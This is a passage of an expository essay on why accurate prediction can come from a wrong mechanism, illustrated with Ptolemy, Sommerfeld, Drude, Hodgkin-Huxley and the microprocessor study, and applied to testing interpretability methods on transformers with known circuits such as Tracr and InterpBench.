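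## Historical theories that predicted well with the wrong mechanism, and the reverse

Ptolemy's theory of the planets is the standard example of a wrong theory that lasted. Astronomers used it for about fourteen centuries to predict where a planet would appear on a given night, usually to within a few degrees, even though it put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. If many accurate theories were wrong in this way, predictive success would be poor evidence that an explanation is right. Sometimes people also have a better account of a mechanism but predict no better with it.

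### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Mars

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every couple of years it moves backwards for some weeks. Ptolemy reproduced this motion by having the planet travel around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger circle. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets, including the Earth, go around the Sun. In his account, Mars only seems to move backwards, because the Earth is overtaking it on a faster inner orbit.

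The two accounts give nearly the same predictions, for a simple geometrical reason. The line of sight from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows:

Earth to Mars = (Earth to Sun) + (Sun to Mars)

We can get from the Earth to Mars by adding the Earth-to-Sun and Sun-to-Mars arrows in either order. If we hold the Earth still and draw the Sun-to-Mars arrow first, its tip traces a large circle centred on the Earth. The Earth-to-Sun arrow, drawn from that tip, traces a smaller circle, which is Ptolemy's epicycle. Mars ends up in the same direction either way. Moving the Sun to the centre therefore doesn't by itself make predictions more accurate, as Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* explains, and Copernicus never gave inaccurate calculations as a reason for his theory.

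The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe checked the predictions of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories against the sky between 1564 and 1601, and Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the results from his notebooks. In his first comparison, made one night when he was seventeen, each theory was closer for two of the four planets he checked. Tables based on Ptolemy missed Saturn by only 7 minutes of arc (60 minutes make a degree), while those based on Copernicus missed it by 2 degrees 24 minutes. For Mars the Copernican tables were better, with an error of 1 degree 8 minutes against 2 degrees 40 minutes. In later years Copernicus was usually closer for Jupiter and Ptolemy for the Sun.

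Both theories could also fail badly. In August 1593 the Ptolemaic prediction put Mars more than 5 degrees too far ahead (about ten times the apparent width of the full moon), and the Copernican one put it more than 4 degrees too far behind. Gingerich's *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* reports that errors of close to 5 degrees recur in both theories for a few weeks every 32 years.

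An astronomer in 1593 who judged by accuracy alone had little reason to prefer Copernicus's theory to Ptolemy's. Copernicus was right that the planets orbit the Sun, but he still built their orbits out of uniform circular motions, and that mistake hid the benefit of the correct idea. Sun-centred predictions became consistently good only after Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, in work published in 1609. Copernicus's theory did have an explanatory advantage from the start. In Ptolemy's system, every planet's motion includes a part that is synchronised with the Sun, and nothing in the system explains why. Copernicus explained that part as an effect of the Earth's own yearly motion.

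The theories also made different predictions about things other than position. Ptolemy's arrangement kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so Venus should never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does. Testing this new kind of prediction produced stronger evidence against Ptolemy's theory than decades of measuring positions had.

### Sommerfeld's formula for the hydrogen atom

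The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the energy levels of hydrogen is a stronger counterexample to prediction as a test of understanding than Ptolemy's astronomy, which was never very accurate. Physicists still accept the formula, but they have abandoned the picture of the atom from which he derived it.

Hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies. Niels Bohr explained most of them in 1913 by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits, which he numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The electron emits light when it drops from one orbit to a lower one, and the frequency depends on the difference in energy. But Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that one of hydrogen's main frequencies is two frequencies very close together. Bohr's theory did not explain this splitting, which is called fine structure.

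Sommerfeld made two changes. First, he allowed elliptical orbits, with a second whole number k to describe their shape. For a given n, k runs from 1 to n, where k = n is a circle and smaller values are more elongated. This alone changes nothing, because all the orbits with the same n still have the same energy. Second, he applied Einstein's theory of relativity, in which an electron's mass increases with its speed. An electron on an elongated orbit moves very fast when it swings close to the nucleus, so the correction is larger for that orbit than for a circle. The energies then become

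E(n, k) = −(13.6 eV × Z² ÷ n²) × [1 + (α²Z² ÷ n²) × (n/k − 3/4)] + much smaller terms

Z is the charge of the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen, and α is a physical constant, about 1/137. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electronvolts (eV) of energy. For n = 2, the fraction n/k is 2 for the ellipse and 1 for the circle. Both levels are at about −3.4 eV, and the formula gives a difference of about 0.000045 eV between them, or 13 parts in a million.

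This matches the splitting that experimenters observe. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) reports that the formula agrees with measurements of hydrogen and of other atoms stripped to a single electron, such as ionised helium. Helium has Z = 2, so the formula predicts a splitting 16 times larger than hydrogen's. Sommerfeld's theory therefore predicted how a tiny effect would change from one element to another, which is much more than fitting one number.

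In modern quantum mechanics, however, the electron behaves as a wave and has no orbit. It also has spin, a built-in angular momentum that interacts with its motion around the nucleus, and Sommerfeld knew about neither the wave behavior nor the spin. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation included waves, spin and relativity, and two other physicists solved it for hydrogen that year. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) sets out the solution, which is exactly Sommerfeld's formula. The only difference is that the whole number k now stands for j + ½, where j is the electron's total angular momentum including spin.

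We can see how this happened by comparing the two theories with one in between, a relativistic wave equation without spin. In that theory, the wave nature of the electron replaces k with l + ½, where l is a whole number starting from 0. Including spin then adds or subtracts another half, which brings back whole numbers.

| Theory | Waves? | Spin? | Values in place of k when n = 2 | Splitting when n = 2, relative to Sommerfeld's |
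|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld, 1916 | No | No | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Relativistic wave equation without spin | Yes | No | ½ and 1½ | 8/3 |
| Dirac, 1928 | Yes | Yes | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The last column comes from the fraction n/k. The two levels differ by 2/1 − 2/2 = 1 when k takes whole-number values, and by 2/(1/2) − 2/(3/2) = 8/3 when it takes half-integer values. Sommerfeld left out two real features of the electron, and for hydrogen the omissions cancel.

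The middle theory is closer to the truth than Sommerfeld's but makes a much worse prediction. Erwin Schrödinger worked it out before his 1926 equation, saw that it gave the wrong fine structure, and withdrew his paper on it. In a 1956 letter, he wrote that Sommerfeld's derivation gives the experimental result only "fortuitously". Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle.

Suslov's analysis makes the coincidence look less like a single stroke of luck. Modern physicists can derive a version of Sommerfeld's rule for choosing orbits as an approximation to a wave equation. Although the rule is approximate, Suslov shows that it leads to the same equation for the energy as the exact solution does for a whole family of forces, including the attraction between a nucleus and an electron. Suslov still calls this a mathematical coincidence, but agreement across a family of problems has some reason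 behind it, even if that reason is in the form of the equations and has nothing to do with orbits.

Physicists exposed the mistake when they tried and failed to derive the energies of ordinary helium, which has two electrons, from the old theory of orbits. More measurements of fine structure in one-electron atoms would not have exposed it, since the formula is right for all of them.

### How fixing one error can make predictions worse

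*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes another case in which errors cancel, with simpler arithmetic. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. Dividing a metal's thermal conductivity by its electrical conductivity and its temperature gives roughly the same number for every metal. In standard units, it ranges from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

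In most metals, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by temperature, is about the same. Paul Drude explained this in 1900 by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of particles that collide with fixed ions. His theory predicts this constant to within about a factor of two. In 1928 Sommerfeld used quantum mechanics to obtain 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ W·Ω/K², in excellent agreement with experiment. In both theories the constant depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity, the energy needed to warm them by one degree. By Sommerfeld's theory, Drude's value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small at room temperature and his heat capacity was about 100 times too large, so the two errors roughly cancelled.

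Pizzochero then considers correcting only one of these errors. Either correction would have brought the theory closer to the truth but made its prediction far worse. Correcting only the speed would have made the prediction about 100 times too large, and correcting only the heat capacity would have made it about 100 times too small.

The same thing could happen in interpretability. Suppose a researcher's explanation of a circuit misdescribes two components in ways that offset each other. Correcting only one description would lower the explanation's predictive accuracy, and a researcher who kept only changes that raised accuracy would undo the correction. The drop in accuracy shows that something in the explanation is wrong, but not that the latest change was a mistake.

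### Hodgkin and Huxley on the nerve impulse

The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley made some of the most successful predictions in biology but declined to claim that they had found the mechanism. They studied the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen level, and measured the current that flowed. They found that lowering this voltage from its resting level makes the membrane briefly more permeable to sodium and then, more slowly, more permeable to potassium.

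Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, put these changes into equations. The membrane's conductance, which measures how easily a current of each kind of ion flows, is

potassium conductance = (maximum value) × n⁴

sodium conductance = (maximum value) × m³ × h

Here n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1. The voltage determines the level each one moves towards and how fast it moves. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one, and n⁴ reproduces both. They mention that a fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

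After fitting the constants to the voltage-clamp measurements, Hodgkin and Huxley used the equations to predict what happens without a clamp, when an impulse travels along the fibre. They had to find the speed by trial and error. The calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity unless they guessed the right speed, which brought it back to its resting value. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the 21.2 they had measured in the same fibre. The equations also reproduced the shape of the impulse, its threshold and the short period afterwards when the nerve can't fire again. But the calculated exchange of potassium ions during an impulse was too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for that.

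They had changed none of the constants to fit the impulse, so this was prediction rather than accommodation, in Douglas's sense. It also applied to a different kind of situation from the one that supplied the data. Even so, they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively imagined, in which potassium crosses the membrane only where four charged particles have moved into position together. They thought that equations of a very different form could have fitted the clamp data just as well, and would probably have predicted the impulse too.

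Hodgkin and Huxley's own experience gave them a reason to be careful about inferring a mechanism from a good fit. A few years earlier, they had supposed that negatively charged molecules carry sodium ions across the membrane. They calculated from this hypothesis how the sodium current should depend on voltage, and the result agreed reasonably well with the current they observed 0.2 milliseconds after a sudden change in voltage. But the hypothesis also implied that a large outward current should come before the inward one. They looked for it and found no sign of it, so they gave up the detailed hypothesis.

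Hodgkin and Huxley did consider one claim established, that fairly simple changes in permeability, which depend on the voltage, are enough to produce the impulse. That claim has survived, and we now know that the ions pass through channels, proteins that open and close in response to voltage. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* dates the confirmation that such channels exist to 1976, and the first crystal of a potassium channel to 1998. It also mistakenly says that the 1952 model postulated the channels. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never refer to ion channels. When a model predicts well, people can easily credit it later with a mechanism that nobody had proposed at the time.

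This case therefore differs from Sommerfeld's. Hodgkin and Huxley were right about which permeabilities change, in what order and in response to what, and they left open what in the membrane changes them. Even the four-particle picture they disowned was close, since potassium channels turned out to have four matching subunits. The predictions supported the claims about permeability because the calculation relied on those claims. They gave almost no support to the four-particle picture, because n⁴ gives the same answer whatever n stands for.

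### Lorenz's equations and the limits of forecasting

Copernicus predicted no better than Ptolemy because part of his account was wrong. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that forecasts can fail even when the whole account is right. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he studied three equations, a much simplified model of a fluid with a heat source underneath:

rate of change of x = 10(y − x)

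rate of change of y = x(28 − z) − y

rate of change of z = xy − (8/3)z

The variable x describes how fast the fluid turns over, and y and z describe differences in temperature. The equations contain no randomness, and we know them exactly because Lorenz wrote them down.

Two runs of the equations that start from nearly the same point soon separate, and the gap grows on average by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of model time. If we know the starting point to within 0.000001, the error reaches 1 after about 15 units, and shortly afterward the forecast is no better than a state picked at random from an earlier run. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 8 units.

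Someone with the equations still understands the system very well. They can forecast the near future, and they know which combinations of values will not occur in the long run. They can also say what would happen if the system were different. For example, if we replace 28 with any positive number below 1, which corresponds to weaker heating, every run settles to zero and the fluid stops moving. By Woodward's standard, a good explanation lets us work out what would happen if things changed, so the equations explain the system well even though their long-range forecasts fail.

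People could abuse this as an excuse for any failed prediction. But we can also use Lorenz's equations to calculate how quickly forecasts should get worse, and a wrong set of equations would generally fail at short range too. The excuse rarely applies to a single forward pass of a neural network, because a researcher can copy the input exactly, which rules out measurement error. It is more plausible for long passages of generated text, because each word a language model produces becomes part of its next input, so a small mistake in predicting an early word can spoil predictions about everything after it.

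### What realists say about these cases

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for realism, the view that good theories describe what exists, including things nobody can see. He wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, it would be hard to explain why calculations about them keep giving the right answers.

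J. J. C. Smart had made a similar argument in 1963, but he wrote of a cosmic coincidence where Putnam wrote of a miracle. Pizzochero argues that this difference matters because calling something a miracle means giving up on explaining it, while we can explain a coincidence. For example, Drude succeeded because two errors cancelled, and we know which ones and by how much. Coincidence is therefore an alternative to truth as an explanation of a theory's success, though usually an unlikely one.

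Larry Laudan made the most influential attack on Putnam's argument in 1981, with a long list of theories that were once successful but that scientists now think are false. The list includes the theories that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that light is carried by an ether. Scientists in the past had as much reason to believe these theories as we have to believe ours, so Laudan expected ours to turn out to be false as well. He also argued that a theory can have little success even when the things it describes are real, as atomic theory did in the eighteenth century.

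Some realists replied that many of the theories on the list were immature and had never predicted much. Another reply is that a theory can be partly right, and that only the parts that produced its successful predictions need to be true. Stathis Psillos defended realism about caloric theory in this way. John Worrall argued that a theory's structure, meaning the relations its equations describe, survives into the next theory even when scientists change their minds about what is being related. This view is called structural realism.

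The modern version of the argument, as Vickers states it in *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, is that a theory whose central working parts were not even approximately true would be incredibly unlikely to make new predictions that are correct to several significant figures. Sommerfeld's theory seems to have done this, and in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, Vickers calls it probably the most dramatic historical challenge that realists face.

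Vickers thinks realists can meet the challenge. As Pizzochero reports the argument, Sommerfeld's rules for choosing orbits were more specific than his derivation needed. A more abstract version that doesn't mention orbits would have worked just as well, and it agrees with Dirac's theory. The elliptical orbits were therefore idle, meaning that the derivation didn't depend on them. Sommerfeld's theory also lacked spin, but Vickers argues that spin is idle too, as far as this formula is concerned. This is hard to reconcile with the wave equation without spin, which makes the splitting 8/3 times too large. Vickers could answer that spin is idle only in Sommerfeld's derivation, but then it is less clear what we learn about the atom by calling spin idle.

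Pizzochero doubts that the same strategy would work for Drude's theory, because the relevant equations did not carry over intact to Sommerfeld's later theory of metals, and some of the relations are reversed. In Drude's theory the electrons' speed depends on temperature and their heat capacity doesn't, while in Sommerfeld's it is the other way round.

Another practical weakness of selective realism is that it works best in hindsight. A physicist in 1920 would surely have listed the elliptical orbit among the working parts of Sommerfeld's theory. Vickers can call it idle because Dirac's theory came later. An interpretability researcher studying a network today has no later theory to consult, but can still test which parts of an explanation its predictions depend on. If the explanation is that a component detects French verbs, the researcher can replace it with the vaguer claim that the component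 detects French text and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, their success was no evidence that the component detects verbs in particular.

### Instrumentalism, constructive empiricism and underdetermination

Instrumentalists require only that a theory predict observations. Copernicus's book opens with a statement of this view, in an anonymous preface that historians attribute to the theologian Andreas Osiander. According to the preface, an astronomer may invent any causes he likes as long as the calculated positions are correct. Osiander was trying to prevent criticism of the idea that the Earth moves.

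In *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), the physicist and historian Pierre Duhem wrote that logic had favoured Osiander over Kepler and Galileo. For Duhem, a physical theory is a system of mathematical statements that summarises experimental laws as simply and exactly as possible, not an explanation. He thought that when a theory correctly predicts something new, we can't help feeling that its classification of the laws reflects a real order in nature. But he held that physicists can't justify this conviction by the methods of their science.

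Bas van Fraassen proposed a more moderate view, constructive empiricism, in 1980. He agrees with realists that a theory about electrons makes claims about electrons, and that these claims are either true or false. But he thinks scientists can accept the theory without believing those claims. They need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. In reply to Putnam, he argues that the success of our theories shouldn't surprise us, because scientists throw away the ones that fail, much as natural selection removes animals that can't survive.

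Jarrett Leplin objected that van Fraassen's explanation shows why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. The objection is fair, but van Fraassen's point still applies when a researcher searches thousands of circuits for a match, because the search alone can explain why the chosen circuit scores well.

Empiricists also rely on underdetermination, where the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. Tycho, for example, proposed that the planets go around the Sun while the Sun goes around a stationary Earth. The distances and directions between these bodies are the same as in Copernicus's Sun-centred system, so Venus shows the same phases, and Galileo's observations fit both systems equally well. Van Fraassen's favourite example is Newton's mechanics, in which no experiment could show whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant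 speed in a straight line.

Astronomers eventually broke the tie in Tycho's case by detecting tiny yearly shifts in the positions of nearby stars, which a moving Earth explains easily, but nobody can break the tie in Newton's mechanics. Sommerfeld's and Dirac's theories were tied only on the energy levels of one-electron atoms, so other observations could separate them. It makes sense to check which other predictions two explanations of a neural network disagree about before concluding that the rival explanation can't be ruled out.

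Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable doesn't fully apply to neural networks, because researchers can read every activation in a network, whereas electrons are too small to see. Researchers disagree about which description of the activations captures the computation. An instrumentalist can still say that any description is acceptable if it predicts well, and some interpretability researchers take this position.

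### How often does accuracy mislead?

The historical cases show that a theory with a wrong mechanism can predict very accurately, even in situations nobody had examined when it was proposed. Like the barometer and flagpole examples, however, they can't show how often this happens, because philosophers did not pick them at random. Philosophers write about Sommerfeld because his success is so surprising, and they rarely write about the many wrong theories that failed their first test or the right theories that predicted what everyone expected.

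Realists can therefore treat these cases as exceptions to a reliable rule. Pizzochero compares this reply to saying that high marks generally come from understanding, even if one student cheated on an exam. He thinks the reply is weak because we can infer little about a particular theory from a claim about most theories. Vickers adds that success comes in degrees and that Sommerfeld's was extremely impressive, so a realist can't easily dismiss it. Both points are reasonable, but neither is an estimate of how often theories that predict well have the wrong mechanism.

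The chance that a successful explanation is wrong depends partly on how many of the candidates were right to begin with. Suppose scientists have 1,000 candidate explanations, of which 100 are right. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the right ones predict well, and that 5 per cent of the wrong ones predict well by luck. Then 90 right explanations and 45 wrong ones pass the test, so a third of the successful explanations are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 were right, 9 right ones and about 50 wrong ones would pass the same test, and roughly 85 per cent of the successful explanations would be wrong. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that realists and their critics both tend to neglect this starting proportion, and that without it they can't use the history of science to settle their dispute.

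We don't know what proportion of scientific theories are right to begin with, and it isn't clear how to count them. We also judge past theories by present ones, which might be wrong too. Interpretability researchers are in a better position, at least in principle, because they can build many systems whose workings they already know, test right and wrong explanations of them, and count how many of the wrong ones pass.

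## Testing analysis methods on a microprocessor and on networks with known circuits

Researchers can learn how a method misleads by trying it on a machine that people already understand. The best-known test of this kind is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to an old computer chip and compared the results with what electrical engineers know about the chip.

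### From a radio to a microprocessor

The idea goes back to *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a humorous essay in which a biologist asked how his colleagues would study a radio using the methods of their own field. In the version in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), an engineer traces the components, draws a circuit diagram and can then build another radio. A biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios. If a radio starts to buzz, the biologist concludes that the missing transistor is necessary for normal sound. That conclusion is true, but it does little to explain how a radio works.

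Brown moved the thought experiment from radios to computers, and Jonas and Kording carried it out. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran the Atari game console. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. The team then used the wiring to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

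Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The chip only started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds, and nobody played because the simulator was too slow.

Engineers know what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Each register holds one byte of data. An arithmetic unit adds the contents of registers, and the chip stores the result or sends it back to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates such as AND, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this explanation their methods would recover.

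### What each method found

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring, using a statistical method they had developed a few years earlier to sort the parts of a system into types according to how they connect. The abstract of Jonas and Kording (2014), *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, claims that the method "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". In a region of the chip that contains three registers, it identified transistors that store data in time with the clock, others that reverse a signal, and others that control when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The 2017 paper presents the same analysis but judges it much more harshly, as superficially impressive and nowhere near an account of how the processor works. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect a mixture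 of local and global wiring patterns.

Next they damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The four counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.) Engineers designed the chip years before *Donkey Kong* existed, and its transistors do simple general jobs such as adding binary digits. A neuroscientist who treated these results like results from a brain might still conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

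Neuroscientists also record how strongly a cell responds to different stimuli, and plot the result as a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular brightness levels, but Jonas and Kording noted that none of the five they showed is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspected that the transistors were busier at some stages of a game than at others, and that the screen happened to be brighter or darker at those stages.

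They then examined how transistors' activity varies together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were very weakly correlated, yet large groups switched on together far more often than they would if the transistors acted independently. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, which neuroscientists often take as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produces nearly the same statistics even though its parts interact in a very simple way.

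Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave signals that resemble recordings from brain tissue. Different regions had different rhythms, and the signals' power decreased at higher frequencies, roughly in the pattern that some researchers take as evidence that a brain is in a "critical" state. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry little information about it.

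Granger causality, which infers causes from predictive accuracy, came closer to recovering the chip's organisation. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y's future better than Y's past alone. By that definition, a falling barometer Granger-causes storms, even though it doesn't cause them. Jonas and Kording applied a version of the test to five regions of the chip, including the two parts of the decoder, the registers, and the accumulator, which stores the results of the chip's arithmetic.

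| What the analysis suggested | What happens in the chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | It does |
| The registers affect the accumulator | They do |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (*Donkey Kong*) | They work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers (*Pitfall*) | It does |

Someone without the engineers' knowledge could not have told from the analysis which arrows were right. Even if every arrow had been right, the arrows would have shown which regions were connected but not what passed between them.

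The last method, matrix factorisation, summarises the activity of thousands of parts as a mixture of a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These matches are real and the signals matter to the chip, but knowing that a processor has a clock and sometimes reads from memory reveals little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording also had a list of known signals to compare the patterns with, which nobody has for a brain.

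### The Donkey Kong transistor

Unlike the tuning curves, the lesion results are true causal findings. Damaging one of those 186 transistors stops one game but not the other two. By Woodward's interventionist standard, the transistor's normal working is a cause of the game starting, but it is a mistake to infer from this what the transistor is for.

Simple addition can produce the mistake. Suppose a chip adds two-digit binary numbers, and damage leaves the carry from the right column to the left stuck at 0. The chip still adds 1 and 2 correctly (01 + 10 = 11), because that sum needs no carry. But when it adds 1 and 1 (01 + 01), it gets 00 instead of 10. If *Donkey Kong* is the only game that needs this carry to start up, it is the only game that fails, even though the damaged part normally carries digits for any program.

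A researcher who believes in *Donkey Kong* transistors could correctly predict the result of every repeated lesion. The researcher's predictions would probably fail for a fourth game, since Jonas and Kording thought their lesion findings unlikely to generalise. Testing predictions on new cases could therefore expose the error, but it would not reveal that the part carries digits. The researcher could easily respond by renaming it a "*Donkey Kong* and *Asteroids* transistor". Ablating a component of a neural network can likewise show that the component affects the output without showing what it does.

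### Perfect prediction from the wiring

The simulator raises a more basic problem for predictive accuracy as a test. It contains only a list of connections and a rule for how a transistor behaves, and Jonas and Kording report that it simulates the processor perfectly. It predicts the chip's output and the state of every part inside. They also ran their lesions in the simulator, so they relied on it to predict the effects of interventions. In principle, it is not limited to the three games. It therefore does well on every kind of prediction researchers use to judge explanations of neural networks.

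Yet an analyst could have the simulator and never learn that the chip has registers, adders and instructions. Jonas and Kording's results make this plausible, because their methods recovered only fragments of this structure, even with complete data from the simulator.

The wiring description arguably does explain the chip, at the lowest of Marr's levels. Nothing in it is false, unlike Sommerfeld's formula, whose accurate predictions came from a wrong picture of the atom. But it doesn't show which transistors work together as a unit or what the unit does. Someone who knows about adders can quickly work out why a stuck carry spoils some sums and not others, whereas someone with only the simulator can find the failing sums by trying them but can't explain why they fail.

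Interpretability researchers are in the same position as this analyst, because they can already predict a trained network's behaviour perfectly by running it. They still need a description in terms of larger parts that a person can reason with.

Prediction could still have helped later, in testing a hypothesis about the chip. Jonas and Kording thought a hypothesis with the right structure would have been reasonably easy to test, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them. But none of their analyses suggested such a hypothesis.

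### Objections and replies

One objection is that engineers designed the chip, while evolution produced the brain. Jonas and Kording agreed that generalising from one to the other requires care, but answered that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also has far fewer modules, it isn't random, and an experimenter can alter any part of it.

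That answer omits that the chip is a general-purpose computer, which makes it harder to analyse. What is specific to *Donkey Kong* is in the game's code, which the chip reads from memory, so the transistors are the wrong place to look for it. Whether biology is similar is debatable. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argued against Lazebnik that organisms do separate code from hardware, with the genome as the code, so biologists can "hack" an organism by editing genes without understanding it deeply. If so, the ability to repair or control something doesn't prove understanding either. A neural network has no such division, because training stores whatever is specific to a task in the same weights that do the computing. A component could therefore be specialised for a task in a way that no transistor in the 6502 is.

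A second complaint is that starting a video game involves many computations at once. Jonas and Kording conceded that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step. But they replied that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement together. The reply works for neuroscience but less well for neural networks, where researchers can choose prompts that differ in a single fact.

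Critics can also say that a skilled analyst would have used the methods less mechanically. The 2017 paper describes its use of them as naïve and allows that newer techniques might do better. The study is good evidence that routine use of these methods can produce impressive results without understanding, but much weaker evidence that no analysis of the same data could succeed.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster sketches an analysis that might succeed. He agrees that lesions across the whole chip would not reveal how it works. But an experimenter could vary the voltage going into a single transistor, measure the output, and soon learn that it is a switch. The experimenter could then do the same with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates, then with small circuits such as adders, and finally use the wiring to fit the pieces together. Every step relies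 on predicting the effects of interventions on parts small enough that an experimenter can try all their inputs. The method also needs a way to decide which parts belong together. Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's, and the same is true of large neural networks.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticises the practice of damaging one element at a time. It argues that the parts of a network depend on one another, so local damage has distant effects, and even an exhaustive series of single lesions can't untangle them. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unimportant might be backups, like the idle attention heads that take over when another head fails. Others may belong to functions that the three games never used.

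Other researchers have accepted the result and adopted the method. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends testing the tools of tinnitus research on fully known systems, even trivial ones. In AI, Seol's *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that probing and activation patching repeat the neuroscientists' mistake by mapping correlations onto a system. This criticism doesn't fit patching, which changes the network and measures the effect. The risk with patching, as with the lesions, is that researchers find a real cause but misdescribe what it does.

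### Transformers with known circuits

Interpretability researchers have built networks with known circuits, which serve the same purpose as the chip. They most want to understand transformers, the network design behind modern language models. A transformer alternates between attention heads and MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary units that process the information at each position in a text.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to operations a transformer can perform. One such program reports, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are x. In the transformer, an MLP marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. For the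 string "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Researchers know which parts of the transformer compute the output because the tool put them there.

Compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own place, whereas trained networks often pack several features into the same units. A method could do well on compiled transformers by exploiting the zeros. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by training new transformers to carry out the same programs. They used the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, adjusting each network until its output matched the program's after each swap.

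That alone was not enough. The swaps only involve parts that are supposed to belong to the circuit, so the training never checks the others. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore be perfect even when other parts affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 3x + 2 using three parts, only one of which should matter. Suppose that part A holds 3x + 2, B holds x, C holds −x, and the output is A + B + C. With x = 1 the output is 5, because B and C cancel. Copying A from a run with x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the explanation predicts. Every other swap of A works too, so the IIA is 100 per cent. But copying B from the same run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output even though the explanation doesn't mention it.

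Gupta and colleagues found the same thing in real training runs. Networks that matched their programs under interchange interventions still had parts outside the intended circuit that affected the output, sometimes strongly. They therefore swapped those parts during training as well, and penalised the network if its output changed. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 transformers. Most are copies of Tracr programs, and one performs a simplified version of indirect object identification, a task that researchers have studied closely in the language model GPT-2. In this task, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary".

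Gupta and colleagues say that even these circuits might not be entirely correct. Replacing a part with its average activity affected the output only when the part was inside the circuit, but setting parts to zero also affected the output for some parts outside it. This result also fits the common opinion that zeroing is an unreliable way to test a part.

### How often the standard methods find the circuit

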